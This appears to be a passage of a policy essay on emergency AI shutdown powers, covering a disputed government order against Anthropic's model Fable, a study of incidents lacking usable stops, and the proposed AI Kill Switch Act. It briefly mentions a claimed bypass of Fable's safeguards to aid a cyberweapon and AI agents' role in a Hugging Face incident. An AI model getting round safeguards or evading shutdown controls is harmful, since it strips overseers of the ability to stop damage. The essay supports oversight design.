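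The evidence behind the June order is still disputed. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and that the result could make a cyberweapon work. Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

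Outsiders can't resolve this dispute without seeing the demonstration. An independent laboratory could have quickly tested the method on Fable and other public models and reported whether Fable was unusually dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment". The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consult other officials but not an independent assessor.

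### How often AI incidents lack a usable stop

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines how often people could have stopped AI systems that caused harm. It covers 1,213 real-world incidents, selected from an initial 1,400. Financial Express reports that about 80% of the 1,213 had no usable stop, and that in four out of five such cases the missing element was legal rather than technical.

In about 970 incidents, there was no usable way to stop the AI system. The obstacle was technical in roughly 194 of them, or 16% of all the incidents analysed, and legal in the other 776. For example, if a lender's AI wrongly rejects loan applicants, its engineers could switch it off in a minute, but the applicants may have no quick way to make them do so.

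Excluding 187 incidents doesn't change the result much. The share of the original 1,400 without a usable stop would fall to about 69% if all 187 had one, and rise to about 83% if none did.

How incidents become public could matter more. When people stop a system early, there may be no harm and nothing to report, so known incidents will tend to overrepresent failures. The finding therefore doesn't mean that people would be unable to stop 80% of AI systems in an emergency.

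The 80% also depends on what counts as a "usable" stop. *The Law of Stop* includes stops that people could have used as well as those they did use, which requires judging in hindsight what was possible. Careful readers might disagree about whether a court order that takes three days was usable. A sample this large must also include many ordinary AI systems, so the percentage may not apply to frontier models. Still, the study gives lawmakers a reason to decide who has authority over a shutdown instead of only requiring companies to build a switch.

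### Objections to emergency shutdown

Many people worry that shutting down a model could harm the services that depend on it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight. The June order caused this kind of harm. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) notes that the order was meant to prevent cyberattacks but also took the models away from people defending against such attacks.

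The AI Kill Switch Act tells the Secretary to consider milder measures than a shutdown, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability, or moving users to an older version. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so some customers could have switched to them. But a backup helps only if it can do the work and doesn't have the same problem. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same frontier models, so a shutdown could disrupt many of them at once.

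False alarms are a similar concern because a large developer may receive many alerts for each real emergency. OpenAI's half-hour check reduces unnecessary shutdowns but gives a real emergency more time to spread. A developer could avoid much of this tradeoff by pausing the suspect agents at once and using the half-hour to decide whether to stop the whole model. If the alarm were false, only a few tasks would need to restart. The developer would still need a safe way to handle work those agents left unfinished.

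A government could also misuse this power against a company it disliked. Rozenshtein reports that the administration had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic, which was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. This shows why a company might not trust the decision, though it doesn't prove that the order was political.

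The AI Kill Switch Act would provide some protection against abuse. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't respond within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. But the order would stay in force during the Secretary's review, and the bill sets no deadline for the court. A company could lose a week of business before getting a first answer, and that answer would come from the official who issued the order. Congress could keep the immediate power to stop a model but make each order expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it.

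Authority is also unclear within companies. IT Brew asks whether the supplier or the customer's head of technology should decide whether to shut down AI that is part of a business's software. Lawmakers have not settled the matter either. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would act, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. One solution is to let either the supplier or the customer pause the AI, but require both to agree before it restarts. This would suit an agent that drafts reports, but not one that runs a power station, where stopping could be dangerous.

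Other critics doubt that a government switch would help at all. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion (*'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also warned that companies might do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety.

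Thierer is probably right about speed. The bill requires the Secretary to establish that an incident occurred and consult two other officials before issuing an order, so the developer will usually be able to act first. But the bill would also require the developer to have a working switch, which is useful even if the government never issues an order. Reason's concern that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction" to the Hugging Face incident is weaker, because the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role.

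A legal minimum would give little protection if companies only had to say they had a shutdown switch. California's proposal for continuing independent checks would address this if the checks included real shutdowns. A developer could move customers away from one data centre, order a shutdown there, and measure how long the last server took to stop and whether any work restarted elsewhere. It could then repeat the test with the network disconnected to see whether the servers stopped when their permission to run expired.
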